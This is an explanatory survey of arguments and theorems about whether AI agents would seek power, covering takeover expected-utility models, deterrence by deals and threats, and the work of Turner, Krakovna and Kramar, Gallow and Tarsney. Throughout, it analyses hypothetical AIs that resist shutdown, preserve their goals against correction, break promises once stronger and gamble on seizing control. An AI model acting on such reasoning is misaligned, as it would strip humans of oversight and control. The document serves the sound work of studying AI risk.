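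An agent that wants power may also have reasons to leave other people with some. Thorstad reports Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity might leave an AI with fewer options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. Someone who conquers a city can no longer trade with it as an equal, or learn what its people would have done if left alone. But this gives an AI a reason to keep people around only if it has a use for them. For the pi calculator, the computers it gained would probably matter more than a few lost options.

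### When a takeover is worth the risk

Whether an AI would try to seize power depends on how well it can achieve its goals without doing so. Suppose an outcome's utility, meaning how well it satisfies the AI's goals, ranges from 0 to 100. A successful takeover has a utility of 100, and a failed one has a utility of 0 because people would shut the AI down. If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt has an expected utility of 100*p*.

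An AI that already has 60 will try only if 100*p* is more than 60, which means its chance of success must be above 60%. An AI that has 5 needs only a chance above 5%. Complete control would be equally useful to both, but the second AI would accept gambles that the first would refuse. Tarsney argues more generally that near-absolute power would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they expected to do very well without it or to lose a great deal by seeking it.

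This is why easily satisfied goals are safer. An AI that only wants to answer today's emails may already be at 99.9, so a takeover would be worth attempting only if it were almost certain to succeed. An AI that wants as many staples as possible might be at 5 or much lower, because people will never let it make more than a small fraction of the staples it could make if it controlled everything.

Now suppose that the AI dislikes harming others, and that attempting a takeover costs it 30 points for this reason, whether or not it succeeds. The expected utility of an attempt falls to 100*p* − 30:

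| What the AI has already | Chance of success it needs | Chance it needs if harming others costs it 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | More than 60% | More than 90% |
| 5 | More than 5% | More than 35% |

If the AI with 60 points would lose more than 40 by harming others, it would never attempt a takeover, however good its chances were. An aversion to harming others can prevent a takeover without being absolute, but it works much better in an AI that is already doing well.

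An aversion also has to apply to the right acts. An AI that hated killing might still take over farmland and let people go hungry, if it didn't count that as killing. An aversion to seeking power would address the problem more directly. Tarsney points out that if agents might have such aversions, we can't be certain that any of them will choose power. But he adds that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it seems natural to assume the agent is as likely to want power for its own sake as to dislike it. Power would still be useful for agents' other goals, so they might on balance seek it. This reasoning again gives equal weight to unknown possibilities, so it doesn't apply to an AI whose designers have worked hard to give it an aversion to seizing power.

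People could also make a takeover less attractive by cooperating with the AI. If they gave the AI that has 5 enough computers and electricity to bring it up to 40, it would need a better than 40% chance of success, instead of 5%, for a takeover to be worthwhile. The threat of being shut down also discourages an attempt. If people merely repaired the AI after a failed attempt and left it with 50, the AI that already has 60 would be risking only 10 points to gain 40, and would break even with a 20% chance of success.

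Deals and threats might stop working as the AI became more capable, because its chance of success could rise. A deal that left it with 60 would work while its chance was 30%, but not once it reached 95%. Bostrom warns about this with his pi calculator, which would cooperate as long as that produced the most digits and turn on people as soon as destroying them would produce more. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that humanity could deter AIs vastly more powerful than itself. They also point out that AIs would have to remain safe for thousands of years, a period over which even nation-states pose a serious risk of causing an extinction-level catastrophe.

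An AI that valued keeping its promises for its own sake would be less of a problem, since it would still have a reason to keep them after it had become much stronger than its partners. Under Bostrom's exception to goal preservation, an AI might make promise-keeping one of its final goals so that people would trust it. But they would need a reliable way to check that it had done so.

### Whether slight concern for people would protect them

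Paul Christiano and Nate Soares have debated whether an AI that cared about people only very slightly would let them live. Christiano thinks it might, because an AI that controlled the solar system could leave people their planet and their sunlight and lose almost none of its resources. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so even a tiny concern for people could be enough.

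Soares is more pessimistic, because an AI could care slightly about people in many ways that wouldn't help them. It might want creatures that resemble humans but are easier to please, or be content to keep a record of everyone who has ever lived. It might also care slightly about many other uses for the Earth. Christiano's argument works only if the AI cares about the people who actually exist and has some respect for what they want.

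Even if slight concern for people took the right form, it would do almost nothing to prevent a takeover. If harming people lowered the AI's score on the 100-point scale by 0.001 points instead of 30, the AI that has 60 points would need a 60.001% chance of success, compared with 60% if it had no concern at all. Its concern could therefore only affect how it treated people during the takeover and afterwards.

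Once the AI was completely secure, it might lose less by sparing people than the 0.001 points it assigned to their survival, so it would let them live. The danger would be greater while people could still fight back. If leaving them alive lowered its chance of success from 90% to 89%, it would lose a whole point, a thousand times the value it placed on their survival. Slight concern therefore protects people best when they are no threat to the AI. By then, they would have lost control of their future and would survive on whatever terms it chose.

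## Theorems about agents with most reward functions

Omohundro and Bostrom used examples to argue that power helps with most goals. Proving this requires precise definitions of "power" and "most goals." Several researchers have tried, and how much we can learn about AI from their theorems depends largely on the definitions they chose.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares made an early attempt. As Tarsney describes their model, the world consists of separate regions, and the agent repeatedly divides its resources among them. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and how many new resources the agent gets. If the agent cares only about region A, and can spend one unit of resources in region B to get back three to use in A, it will do so whatever happens to B. This fits Bostrom's picture of an AI that takes resources from people it doesn't care about. But Tarsney points out that a result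 based on such specific rules gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

### States, rewards and patience

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a more general model, the Markov decision process, which is standard in reinforcement learning. The world is always in one of a finite number of states, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. At each step the agent receives the number that the reward function assigns to the current state.

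A discount rate, written γ (gamma), measures how much the agent cares about later rewards. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 to the agent when it is one step away and 8.1 when it is two steps away. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient, and an agent with γ = 0 cares only about the next state it enters. The optimal policy is the way of acting that earns the largest total discounted reward.

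An agent with an optimal policy never makes a mistake. It also always knows which state it is in, which is rarely true of a robot or a person. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits, but expect their main conclusions to carry over to less perfect agents.

### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues define a state's power as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. They write their measure in capitals:

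POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the largest total reward that an agent can earn starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s. The average is over reward functions drawn from some probability distribution, so a state has high POWER if it is a good starting point for many of them. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent will collect that reward whatever it does next. The fraction at the front converts the total into a reward per step, because totals would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

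If an agent is in a shutdown state that it can never leave, with a reward of 0.5 at every step and γ = 0.9, its total discounted reward is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Subtracting the first step's 0.5 leaves 4.5, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.5, which is the reward the agent gets at each step.

In their main example, an agent stands at a junction where it can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. It can't come back from any of these. The room on the right has two places where the agent can stay for as long as it likes, and it can move between them. The room on the left also has two places, but the agent can stay in only one of them and has to leave the other after a single step. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

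- **Shutdown** has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random number.
- **The room on the right** has a POWER of 2/3. The agent can compare two rewards and settle in the better place, and the higher of two random numbers averages 2/3. (The highest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1).)
- **The room on the left** comes in between, at about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. If the better reward is in the place where the agent can't stay, it can collect that reward only at every other step.

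These figures depend on the distribution over reward functions. If we knew that the agent was rewarded only for being shut down, the shutdown state would have the highest POWER.

The action that leads to more POWER isn't always the best one, either. Turner and colleagues give an example in which it is best only a third of the time. A road map with the same numbers shows how. A traveller can go straight to village A or village B. One-way roads lead from A to B and from B to C, and the traveller can settle in any of the three. For a very patient traveller, A has a POWER of 3/4, because all three villages are still available from there, while B has only 2/3. But going to A makes sense only if A is the best village, because going through A to reach B or C wastes a day.

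### What "most" means

Since POWER depends on the distribution over reward functions, Turner and colleagues defined "most reward functions" without choosing a distribution, by swapping rewards between states. In their sense, most reward functions favour one action over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of its swapped versions favour the first action as favour the second.

The proof pairs reward functions. If a reward function makes the left-hand room the better choice, swapping the rewards in that room with those of matching places on the right makes the right-hand room better. So every reward function that favours left has a partner that favours right. Some reward functions that favour right have no partner that favours left, because the right-hand room has an extra option.

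In the simplest case, an agent chooses among k final states, each equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is one of these states, so it is the best choice with probability 1/k, which is 25% with four states and 0.1% with 1,000.

In the junction example, the agent can stay forever in any of four states: shutdown, one place on the left and two on the right. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three quarters of the swapped versions of any reward function. The result applies to an ideal agent that maximizes average reward over an unlimited future. With γ = 0, the agent would be as likely to go left as right, because its later options wouldn't affect its choice.

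### Agents that don't find the best policy

Turner and Tadepalli also wanted to know whether less rational agents would behave in the same way. They use the video game Pac-Man, in which a character eats things in a maze and dies if a ghost catches it. In their simplified version the game can end with the ghost, a cherry or an apple, and these are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. One agent picks the ending with the most points and another picks the one with the fewest:

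| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Agent that wants the most points | Agent that wants the fewest points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Dies | Eats the apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Dies | Eats the cherry |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Eats the cherry | Eats the apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Eats the apple | Eats the cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Eats the cherry | Dies |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Eats the apple | Dies |

Both agents survive in four of the six cases. A third agent, which picks at random from the endings worth at least 3 points, always survives in two cases and has a 50% chance of surviving in each of the other four.

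Swapping the points can change each agent's choice from death to survival. Turner and Tadepalli call such decision-making *retargetable*. If n swaps each turn a preference for death into one for survival, and they never produce the same result, then at least n/(n + 1) of the versions don't favour death. Here the ghost's points can be swapped with the cherry's or the apple's, so n is 2 and the fraction is two thirds. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that runs into the ghost regardless of the points.

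The theorem also covers an agent that ignores the points and picks one of the three endings at random. This agent survives two times out of three, but only because it stays alive in two of the three endings. It has no use for power. The theorem therefore applies more widely than Bostrom's argument, but it doesn't always support his explanation that agents stay alive because doing so helps them get what they want.

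Turner and Tadepalli give a more realistic example, Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which a player explores a temple full of traps. The first room contains a key, while the swords, torches and amulets are all elsewhere. If each type of item has a positive value, the key is the most valuable in only a quarter of the ways of rearranging these values among the four types. An ideal agent that knows how to reach every item would therefore leave the first room in at least three quarters of them. But DQN, a well-known learning system from 2015, never picked up even the first key. It never found a sword either, so changing the value of swords could not have affected its behavior.

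Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. Better methods plausibly will be more retargetable, since a method that can train a system to do many things is more useful than one that can't. But the conclusion about power-seeking also requires an assumption about what people will train systems to do, and developers don't choose that at random.

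### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to include training in the theory. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. This set can contain more than one goal. For example, going right and getting the coin explained the coin-seeking agent's behaviour in training equally well, though it had learned to go right.

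Suppose the agent enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. Training never tested the rewards of these new states, so swapping those rewards among the states gives another goal that fits the training just as well.

For example, let γ be 0.9, and let the agent either shut down or go to a workshop and stay there. In this model the agent collects the shutdown reward once but the workshop reward at every step, so the workshop's discounted total is ten times its reward. If the shutdown reward is 3 and the workshop reward is 0.2, the totals are 3 for shutdown and 2 for the workshop, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the rewards, the totals are 0.2 for shutdown and 30 for the workshop, so the agent goes to the workshop. If there are n places like the workshop, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set lead the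 agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such places, that is at least 90%.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions, and some matter a great deal. One is that no reward is negative. If rewards could be negative, an agent that expected a long series of losses would do better to shut down. They also assume that the agent learns a goal and that every goal in the set is equally likely, which is the principle of indifference again.

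The coin example also gives a reason to doubt that second assumption. The agent learned the wrong goal, but that goal was a simple rule it kept following in unfamiliar levels, not one that gave those levels arbitrary rewards. If trained systems usually extend simple rules in this way, most of the swapped goals are far less likely than the rule the system actually learned, and counting them doesn't help much in predicting what it will do. Much would then depend on whether the rule it learned happened to favour staying switched on.

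### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

The argument for catastrophe needs the premise that many agents would pursue power until humanity permanently lost control of its future. Thorstad objects that the theorems are mainly about whether an agent would avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues connect the two only with a conjecture that very patient optimal agents would gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

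The junction example has no other agents. The agent can choose to enter the shutdown state, but nobody is trying to make it do so. Turner and colleagues admit that they don't yet know when seeking POWER would disempower others. Keeping options open can also be harmless. They suggest that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase straight away, because it would have fewer options afterwards. As Thorstad points out, an agent can also seek POWER in this technical sense to help humanity or save the whales.

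The best reply is that in real life people do sometimes want to switch a system off. Control of the off switch is zero-sum, so an agent that resists shutdown already takes some power from them. If they keep trying, the agent may need a more permanent way to stop them.

That is a good reason to worry about an agent that resists shutdown, but it doesn't show how far the agent would go. A takeover could fail, and counting options ignores that risk. Suppose an agent can already settle in either of two states, so its POWER is 2/3. If it attempts a takeover and succeeds, it can choose from nine states, and its POWER is 9/10. If it fails, people shut it down, and its POWER is 1/2. If the chance of success is *p*, the average POWER after an attempt is 0.9*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is more than 2/3 only if *p* is above about 42%. Even if success gave the agent unlimited states to choose from, its POWER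 could not exceed 1, so *p* would still have to be above a third.

The theorems are hard to apply to cases like this one. They require one set of options to contain a copy of another, and Turner and colleagues note that irregular chance events can make this condition hard to meet. So the theorems are better evidence about an agent that can safely keep its options open than about one that has to gamble to get more.

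### Dreamland

Thorstad also argues that if the theorems were a good guide to behaviour, the danger would be easy to remove. In his example, engineers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland.

Say there are now 1,000 states where the agent could stay forever, 997 in Dreamland and three outside it. By the same counting, the best of these states will be in Dreamland for 99.7% of the ways of arranging a set of different rewards among them. A very patient agent would therefore usually go into Dreamland and stay there.

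Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two options. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case engineers can make AI safe by building a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that counting 500 sheep is much like counting 501, and wouldn't be tempted to go. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but it means that the number of available states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, so the fact that shutdown is only one state is weak evidence that an agent would avoid it.

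The best reply is to accept the second option and argue from what agents might want instead of from the number of states. Bostrom's pi calculator would have no interest in Dreamland unless it could calculate more digits there. Many other goals concern things in the outside world, such as staples, money or people's health, which an agent could not affect from Dreamland. This reply preserves Bostrom's informal argument, but it relies on an assumption about which goals are likely, and the theorems were attractive partly because they seemed to need little information about goals.

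Whoever builds the model also decides how to divide the world into states. Counting shutdown as one state and everything else as thousands makes survival look overwhelmingly likely. The same problem arose with the ten invented goals, where splitting "help people" into 91 goals made kindness seem almost certain.

### Swapped rewards and the agent people actually trained

Thorstad's most important objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on swapped versions of them. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If we swap the numbers, he robs her. But that doesn't mean he was ever likely to, because his values didn't come from randomly assigning numbers to actions.

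Suppose he could also blackmail the old lady or murder her, which he values at −150 and −500. Most ways of swapping the four numbers among his options would now make him a criminal, but he is no more dangerous than before.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power only when we have no other information, and that we do have some, since AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They added that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

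Krakovna and Kramar's work provides a better reply. In their model, a swapped goal fits everything the agent did in training, so the agent might actually have it. Thorstad's upbringing gave him plenty of evidence about robbery, so it makes little sense to swap his values about it. But an AI's training might include nothing like a real opportunity to take control of a data centre, in which case its good behaviour in training would be compatible with several attitudes to that opportunity.

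This shows that good behaviour in training doesn't rule out a dangerous goal, but it doesn't show that most of the goals an AI is likely to learn are dangerous. Whether they are depends on how training generalises. Thorstad expects an intelligent system with reasonably good training to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. This is optimistic, because a system could conclude that shutdown is better and still not be motivated to choose it.

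### Turner's later criticism

Turner, too, once drew alarming conclusions from these results. Turner (2022) predicted in a doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Turner also estimated a chance of about 70% that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years.

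Turner has since become one of the sharpest critics of this way of arguing. He mainly objects that people confuse the reward function in the theorems with what a trained system wants. In the theorems, the agent chooses whatever earns the most reward. A trained network may not be trying to get reward, because training only uses reward to adjust it. Turner and Tadepalli mention this point in a footnote. Turner later went much further, saying that he had misdirected thousands of hours of work on power-seeking theorems because of this confusion. He now regards his two best-known power-seeking papers as irrelevant counting arguments.

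Two features of the later theorems partly address his objection. Krakovna and Kramar allow the agent to learn a goal that differs from the training reward. Retargetability requires only that changing the reward function would change what the finished system does; the agent doesn't have to want reward. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to altering the reward circuits in a person's brain, which would presumably change that person's priorities even if they had never heard of reward circuits.

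But neither answer makes the swapped versions equally likely, so Turner's criticism of counting still stands. His criticism doesn't imply that AI is safe, and he still worries that people will deliberately turn AI models into autonomous agents and give them large-scale projects. If such an agent plans well and has an open-ended task, the simple point behind the theorems applies to it, since it can't keep working on the task after someone has switched it off. To estimate how often this would lead to harm, we would need to know what tasks people give such agents and what else the agents care about.

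## What decision theory predicts for an agent with random desires

The theorems about reward functions describe an agent that collects a reward at every step. What people want is usually hard to express in those terms. Someone may want to have kept a promise, or want their grandchildren to live well, and an AI's goals might be just as hard to express as step-by-step rewards. Two philosophers have used a more general model, in which an agent maximises expected utility and can have any preferences about how the world turns out.

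In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false. Tarsney (2025) concludes that it contains an important truth. Their theorems are compatible, and their conclusions differ because they make different assumptions about random desires and about what an agent can care about.

### Picking desires at random

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and supposes that we know nothing about what she wants. A "world", in his sense, is a complete history of the universe, and Sia's desires give each possible world a number. He calls her desires random if our beliefs about them meet these conditions:

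- We expect her to like every world equally.
- She is as likely to like a world more than this average by some amount as to like it less by the same amount.
- Learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that Sia has desires and that, without careful design, they would be random in this way. He thinks people could reasonably doubt both assumptions. Plenty of software does its job without wanting anything, and an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than something else.

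Gallow also lets Sia care about her own acts. Suppose she can choose any one of three gifts, or a surprise, which will be one of the three. If she cares only about which gift she ends up with, the surprise can never be better than choosing her favourite. If she also enjoys surprises, she might prefer it. Gallow calls a decision *grand-world* if each world includes the act that led to it, so that different acts never lead to the same world, and *small-world* if different acts can lead to the same world.

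Gallow prefers grand worlds because real agents can care about what they do as well as what results from it. An AI that wants to calculate pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to seize a power station, and a model should allow for that. But using grand worlds makes it harder to show that anything is useful. Hanging a picture with a hammer and hanging it without one lead to different worlds, and under Gallow's conditions, how much Sia likes one is independent of how much she likes the other.

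### Even odds, and three exceptions

Gallow proves that if Sia chooses between two acts in a one-off decision, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. This is because we can reverse any set of desires, so that whatever was above average is now below it by the same amount. The reversed desires are just as likely as the originals, and they favour the other act.

Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance that the first superintelligence will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. But that figure depends on how many acts are listed. Gallow proves that in a grand-world choice among *n* acts, each has a chance of at least 1/2^(n−1). That minimum is 25% with three acts, 12.5% with four, and less than 0.1% with eleven. Listing more versions of a harmless act would therefore lower the guaranteed minimum for a takeover.

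A more useful question is whether Sia favours some kinds of act over others. Gallow says there is a bias towards an act if her chance of choosing it from a list of *n* is better than 1/*n*. An act can meet this standard and still be very unlikely, just as people who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034 but very unlikely to say either. Gallow finds three biases in this sense.

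**Leaving less to chance.** Suppose Sia can eat at a restaurant where she knows what she will get, or at one of two others where the chef tosses a coin to choose between two dishes. The value of the known meal is a single random number. The expected utility of each coin toss is the average of two random numbers, and averages tend to be less extreme. The known meal is therefore the most likely of the three to be the best, and also the most likely to be the worst. If the random numbers follow a bell curve, she chooses it about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%. If there were only one coin-tossing restaurant, she would be equally likely to choose either restaurant.

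Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each world it might lead to, adding the squares and taking the square root. The known meal scores 1, and each coin toss scores √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71. When desires follow a bell curve, raising an act's score makes Sia more likely to choose it, all else being equal.

This bias doesn't obviously favour anything on Bostrom's list. Inventing new technology or redesigning one's own mind usually makes the future harder to predict. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to get rid of them would depend on how they fought back, which could make its outcome very uncertain.

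**Having more choices later.** A game show offers Sia a different prize each day for ten days. She can take that day's prize and go home, or wait for the next one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a 10% chance that she likes the first one best, so there is a 90% chance that she will wait.

Gallow distinguishes two kinds of agent, because philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should make a series of decisions. A *resolute* agent picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. Nine of the ten possible plans begin with waiting. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what she will choose later and compares today's prize with the best one she expects to get by waiting. Both kinds favour waiting, though Gallow warns that one may have a stronger bias than the other in other decisions.

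**Keeping the same desires.** Next month Sia will choose between a holiday by the sea and one in the mountains. Tonight she can take a pill that will make her prefer the sea. There are three worlds she could end up in:

- She refuses the pill and goes to the sea.
- She refuses the pill and goes to the mountains.
- She takes the pill and goes to the sea.

If she refuses the pill, she will get whichever of the first two worlds she likes better. If she takes it, she will get the third. When the values of all three are independent and come from the same distribution, each world has a 1/3 chance of being her favourite, so she refuses 2/3 of the time. Gallow says only that the chance is more than half, because his general conditions allow the values of some worlds to vary more than those of others. Under the same assumptions that give 2/3, she would refuse 10/11 of the time, or about 91%, if she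 had ten holidays to choose from instead of two.

Sia is still biased towards refusing the pill when she also cares about the pill itself, but the bias would be stronger if she cared only about the holiday. Half the time she would prefer the mountains and refuse the pill. The other half she would prefer the sea and have no reason to choose either way. If she tossed a coin in those cases, she would refuse the pill 75% of the time overall.

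There are exceptions. Suppose Sia's only goal is to press a left-hand button as often as possible, but pressing it makes her want only to press a right-hand button, and pressing that one makes her want only to press the left. She can keep her original goal only by never pressing the left button, and so never getting what she wants. The result also assumes that she judges the future by her present desires, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rationality requires this.

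This bias supports Bostrom the most of the three. An AI that would rather keep its desires has a reason to stop people from shutting it down to change those desires. Gallow accepts this, but points out that people who threaten Sia's desires in one way may help her satisfy them in another. Whether she would attack these people depends on what she wants and what else she could do.

### Russian roulette

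An agent that likes having choices won't necessarily try to stay alive. In Gallow's example, Sia can either stop, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, which has a 1/6 chance of killing her. If she survives, she faces the same choice again.

If the game lasts at most nine rounds, Sia has ten possible plans, since she can plan to play any number of rounds from zero to nine. If a resolute Sia is equally likely to choose any plan, as Gallow supposes, there is a 90% chance that she will play at least one round. A plan to play five rounds would kill her about 60% of the time. She is biased towards acts that *might* give her more choices, even when those acts could easily leave her with none.

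This shows that the option with more later choices isn't always the one that makes survival more likely. But the example depends on stopping leaving Sia no further choices. Outside a game, someone who puts down the gun can go on to do many other things. Suppose that stopping lets Sia choose among 100 further outcomes, each with a random value between 0 and 1, and that dying has a random value in the same range. The best of the 100 will be worth about 0.99 on average. Even if surviving a round guaranteed her an outcome worth 1, playing would be worth only 5/6 plus a sixth of the value of dying. That beats 0.99 only if dying is worth more than about 0.94, so Sia would stop at least 94% of the time. Random desires do tend to favour survival when staying alive leaves many outcomes to choose from and dying leads to only one.

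### The missing tools

After Gallow posted a draft of his paper *Instrumental Convergence?* online, several readers objected to the assumption that Sia's feelings about one world are independent of her feelings about every other. If she loves a world with a million staples, she will probably quite like a world with a million and one. One reader suggested generating her desires with a Gaussian process, a standard way to produce random functions that can give similar values to similar inputs. Gallow replied that he had used the most natural distribution he could think of, and asked what his critics would use instead.

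In an exchange in *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, Jeremy Gillen raised a different objection, that none of Gallow's models contained an act resembling gaining resources or improving technology. Gallow answered that he had wanted to prove things about every possible decision, not to model a particular one.

Gillen replied that the theorem about even odds is true of any two complete plans but doesn't answer the question that matters for Bostrom's thesis, which is whether nearly all the best plans begin in similar ways. For example, one plan might be to make a million small changes to the world, and another to improve one's technology first and then make 999,999 bigger changes. A random agent may be equally likely to prefer either plan, even if nearly all the best plans begin with improving technology.

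Gallow had already acknowledged that two biases compete in such a case. An early act that opens up more choices appears in more plans, but those plans may also leave more to chance. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose Sia stands at 0 on a road with places numbered from −100 to 100, and she has ten turns. On the first turn she can move left, move right, stay where she is, or build a motor. On each later turn she can move left, move right, or stay. Each move takes her one place without the motor and ten places with it.

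- Suppose every complete history has its own independent random value. Each of the four first moves leads to 3^9 = 19,683 possible histories, so each has a 25% chance of leading to her favourite. There is no bias towards the motor.
- Suppose instead that she wants to finish as close as possible to a favourite place, which is equally likely to be any of the 201. Building the motor is now the best first move for 170 of them, or about 85%.

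The two objections are closely related. A tool is normally useful because it gets an agent closer to what it wants, and there is no such thing as getting closer if neighbouring worlds have unrelated values. Gallow's independence condition therefore removes much of what makes tools useful, even though it looks like a modest way to represent ignorance. This seriously weakens his negative conclusion about technology and resources, but it doesn't establish Bostrom's thesis, because the 85% figure, too, depends on an assumption about Sia's goals.

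Another reader went further and argued that "most goals" has no clear meaning until someone specifies a distribution, and that the only distribution that isn't arbitrary is the one AI training actually produces.

### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney also starts from ignorance about an agent's goals, but he doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent. His random agent has a utility function from a distribution that meets these conditions:

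- Any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as the same assignment with the utilities swapped around.
- The distribution rules out no region of possible utility functions in advance.
- The agent is almost certain not to value every outcome equally, since it would then have no real goals.

These conditions allow some connections between outcomes that Gallow's exclude. For example, nearly every agent might like one outcome and dislike all the rest, so once we find the outcome an agent likes, we can infer that it probably dislikes the others. But the conditions don't allow neighbouring places on the road to have especially similar values, because swapping utilities between places would break that pattern. Tarsney therefore avoids only part of the objection to Gallow.

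In decision theory, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, such as a 70% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of nothing. Tarsney's idea is that an agent has more power when it can bring about a larger set of lotteries. Unlike POWER in the theorems of Turner and colleagues, this definition doesn't involve an average over goals. But there are several ways to say that one set is larger than another, and he proves something different about each:

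| Relation | Option A gives more power than option B if… | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | Is more likely to choose A than B |
| Interiority | A also leaves room around B's lotteries in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | A would include B if some outcomes changed places | Is at least as likely to choose A as B |
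| Permuted interiority | A would leave room around B's lotteries in every direction if some outcomes changed places | Is more likely to choose A than B |

A drinks machine that offers tea or coffee includes everything offered by a machine that has only tea. A customer who prefers tea has no reason to choose either machine over the other, so customers won't necessarily choose the bigger menu. In an example of interiority, one machine serves tea, coffee or juice at random, with a 1/3 chance of each. A second machine serves the drink the customer asks for half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. Anyone who doesn't like all three drinks equally will choose the second machine.

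The permuted relations are more flexible, because the two options don't have to offer any of the same things. But permuted inclusion doesn't always make the more powerful option more popular. Suppose machine B serves coffee with probability 1/2, tea with probability 1/3 and juice with probability 1/6. Machine A offers a choice between two settings:

- Coffee 1/3, tea 1/2, juice 1/6
- Coffee 1/6, tea 2/3, juice 1/6

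If coffee and tea were swapped, A's first setting would be the same as B, so A has more power in the permuted sense. But a random customer is equally likely to choose A or B, because coffee lovers will choose B, tea lovers will choose A, and the customer is equally likely to be either. A's extra setting gives tea lovers even more tea, but they would have chosen A without it.

Tarsney thinks inclusion and interiority cover several items on Bostrom's list. A dead agent can't affect anything, so it has only one lottery available. A living agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options. An agent that receives free information can ignore it, so the information takes no lotteries away. Money and energy may improve an agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is, though Tarsney says this connection is more tenuous. An agent will also accept a small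 enough risk of a bad outcome to gain power in the sense of interiority.

If outcomes are grand worlds and Sia cares whether she is alive, then being alive and idle is a different outcome from being dead, even if the rest of the universe is the same. She can't get the dead agent's lottery by doing nothing, so being alive doesn't include it. More generally, neither inclusion nor interiority can hold between two acts that never lead to the same world. Gallow's approach covers more kinds of agent, but Tarsney's fits Bostrom's pi calculator better, because that agent values its survival only as a way to get more digits.

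Tarsney concedes that even without this complication, inclusion and interiority will rarely hold exactly, because most real choices close off some possibilities. He defends them as useful approximations.

### Easily pleased and hard to please

These relations leave many pairs of options unranked. Tarsney proves that no measure that gives every situation a score for power can reliably predict what a random agent will choose.

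His proof works for three or more outcomes. The four-outcome case is like a raffle with four prizes and two kinds of ticket. A *veto* ticket lets the agent rule out one prize and gives it a 1/3 chance of each of the others. A *boost* ticket lets it raise its chance of one prize to 1/2 and leaves a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

- An easily pleased agent values three prizes at 1 and one at 0. With a veto it rules out the bad prize and expects 1. With a boost it expects 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6, so it chooses the veto.
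- A hard-to-please agent values one prize at 1 and three at 0. With a veto it expects 1/3. With a boost it expects 1/2, so it chooses the boost.

The first agent wants protection from the worst outcome, and the second wants a better chance of the best one. If the boost gives more power than the veto, a population made up almost entirely of easily pleased agents will nearly always choose less power. If the veto gives more power, a population made up almost entirely of hard-to-please agents will do the same. If the tickets give equal power, neither should be more popular, but in each of these populations one is. Tarsney's conditions allow both populations, as long as each prize is equally likely to be the odd one out and a few agents have other kinds of preferences.

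Under Gallow's conditions, the odds that the veto is better are even. If an agent's values for the four prizes, from lowest to highest, are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the veto is better when *b* + *c* is more than *a* + *d*. Turning all the values upside down reverses this inequality, and the conditions make the reversed values just as likely as the originals. But this result assumes, in effect, that easily pleased agents are exactly as common as hard-to-please ones, which nobody has shown to be true of AI.

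### Near-absolute power

The difficulty disappears if the agent can choose its prize. Both agents then expect 1, and no ticket could offer either of them more. Tarsney calls the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty *absolute power*. It includes every possible lottery, so it is at least as good as any other position for every agent in his model.

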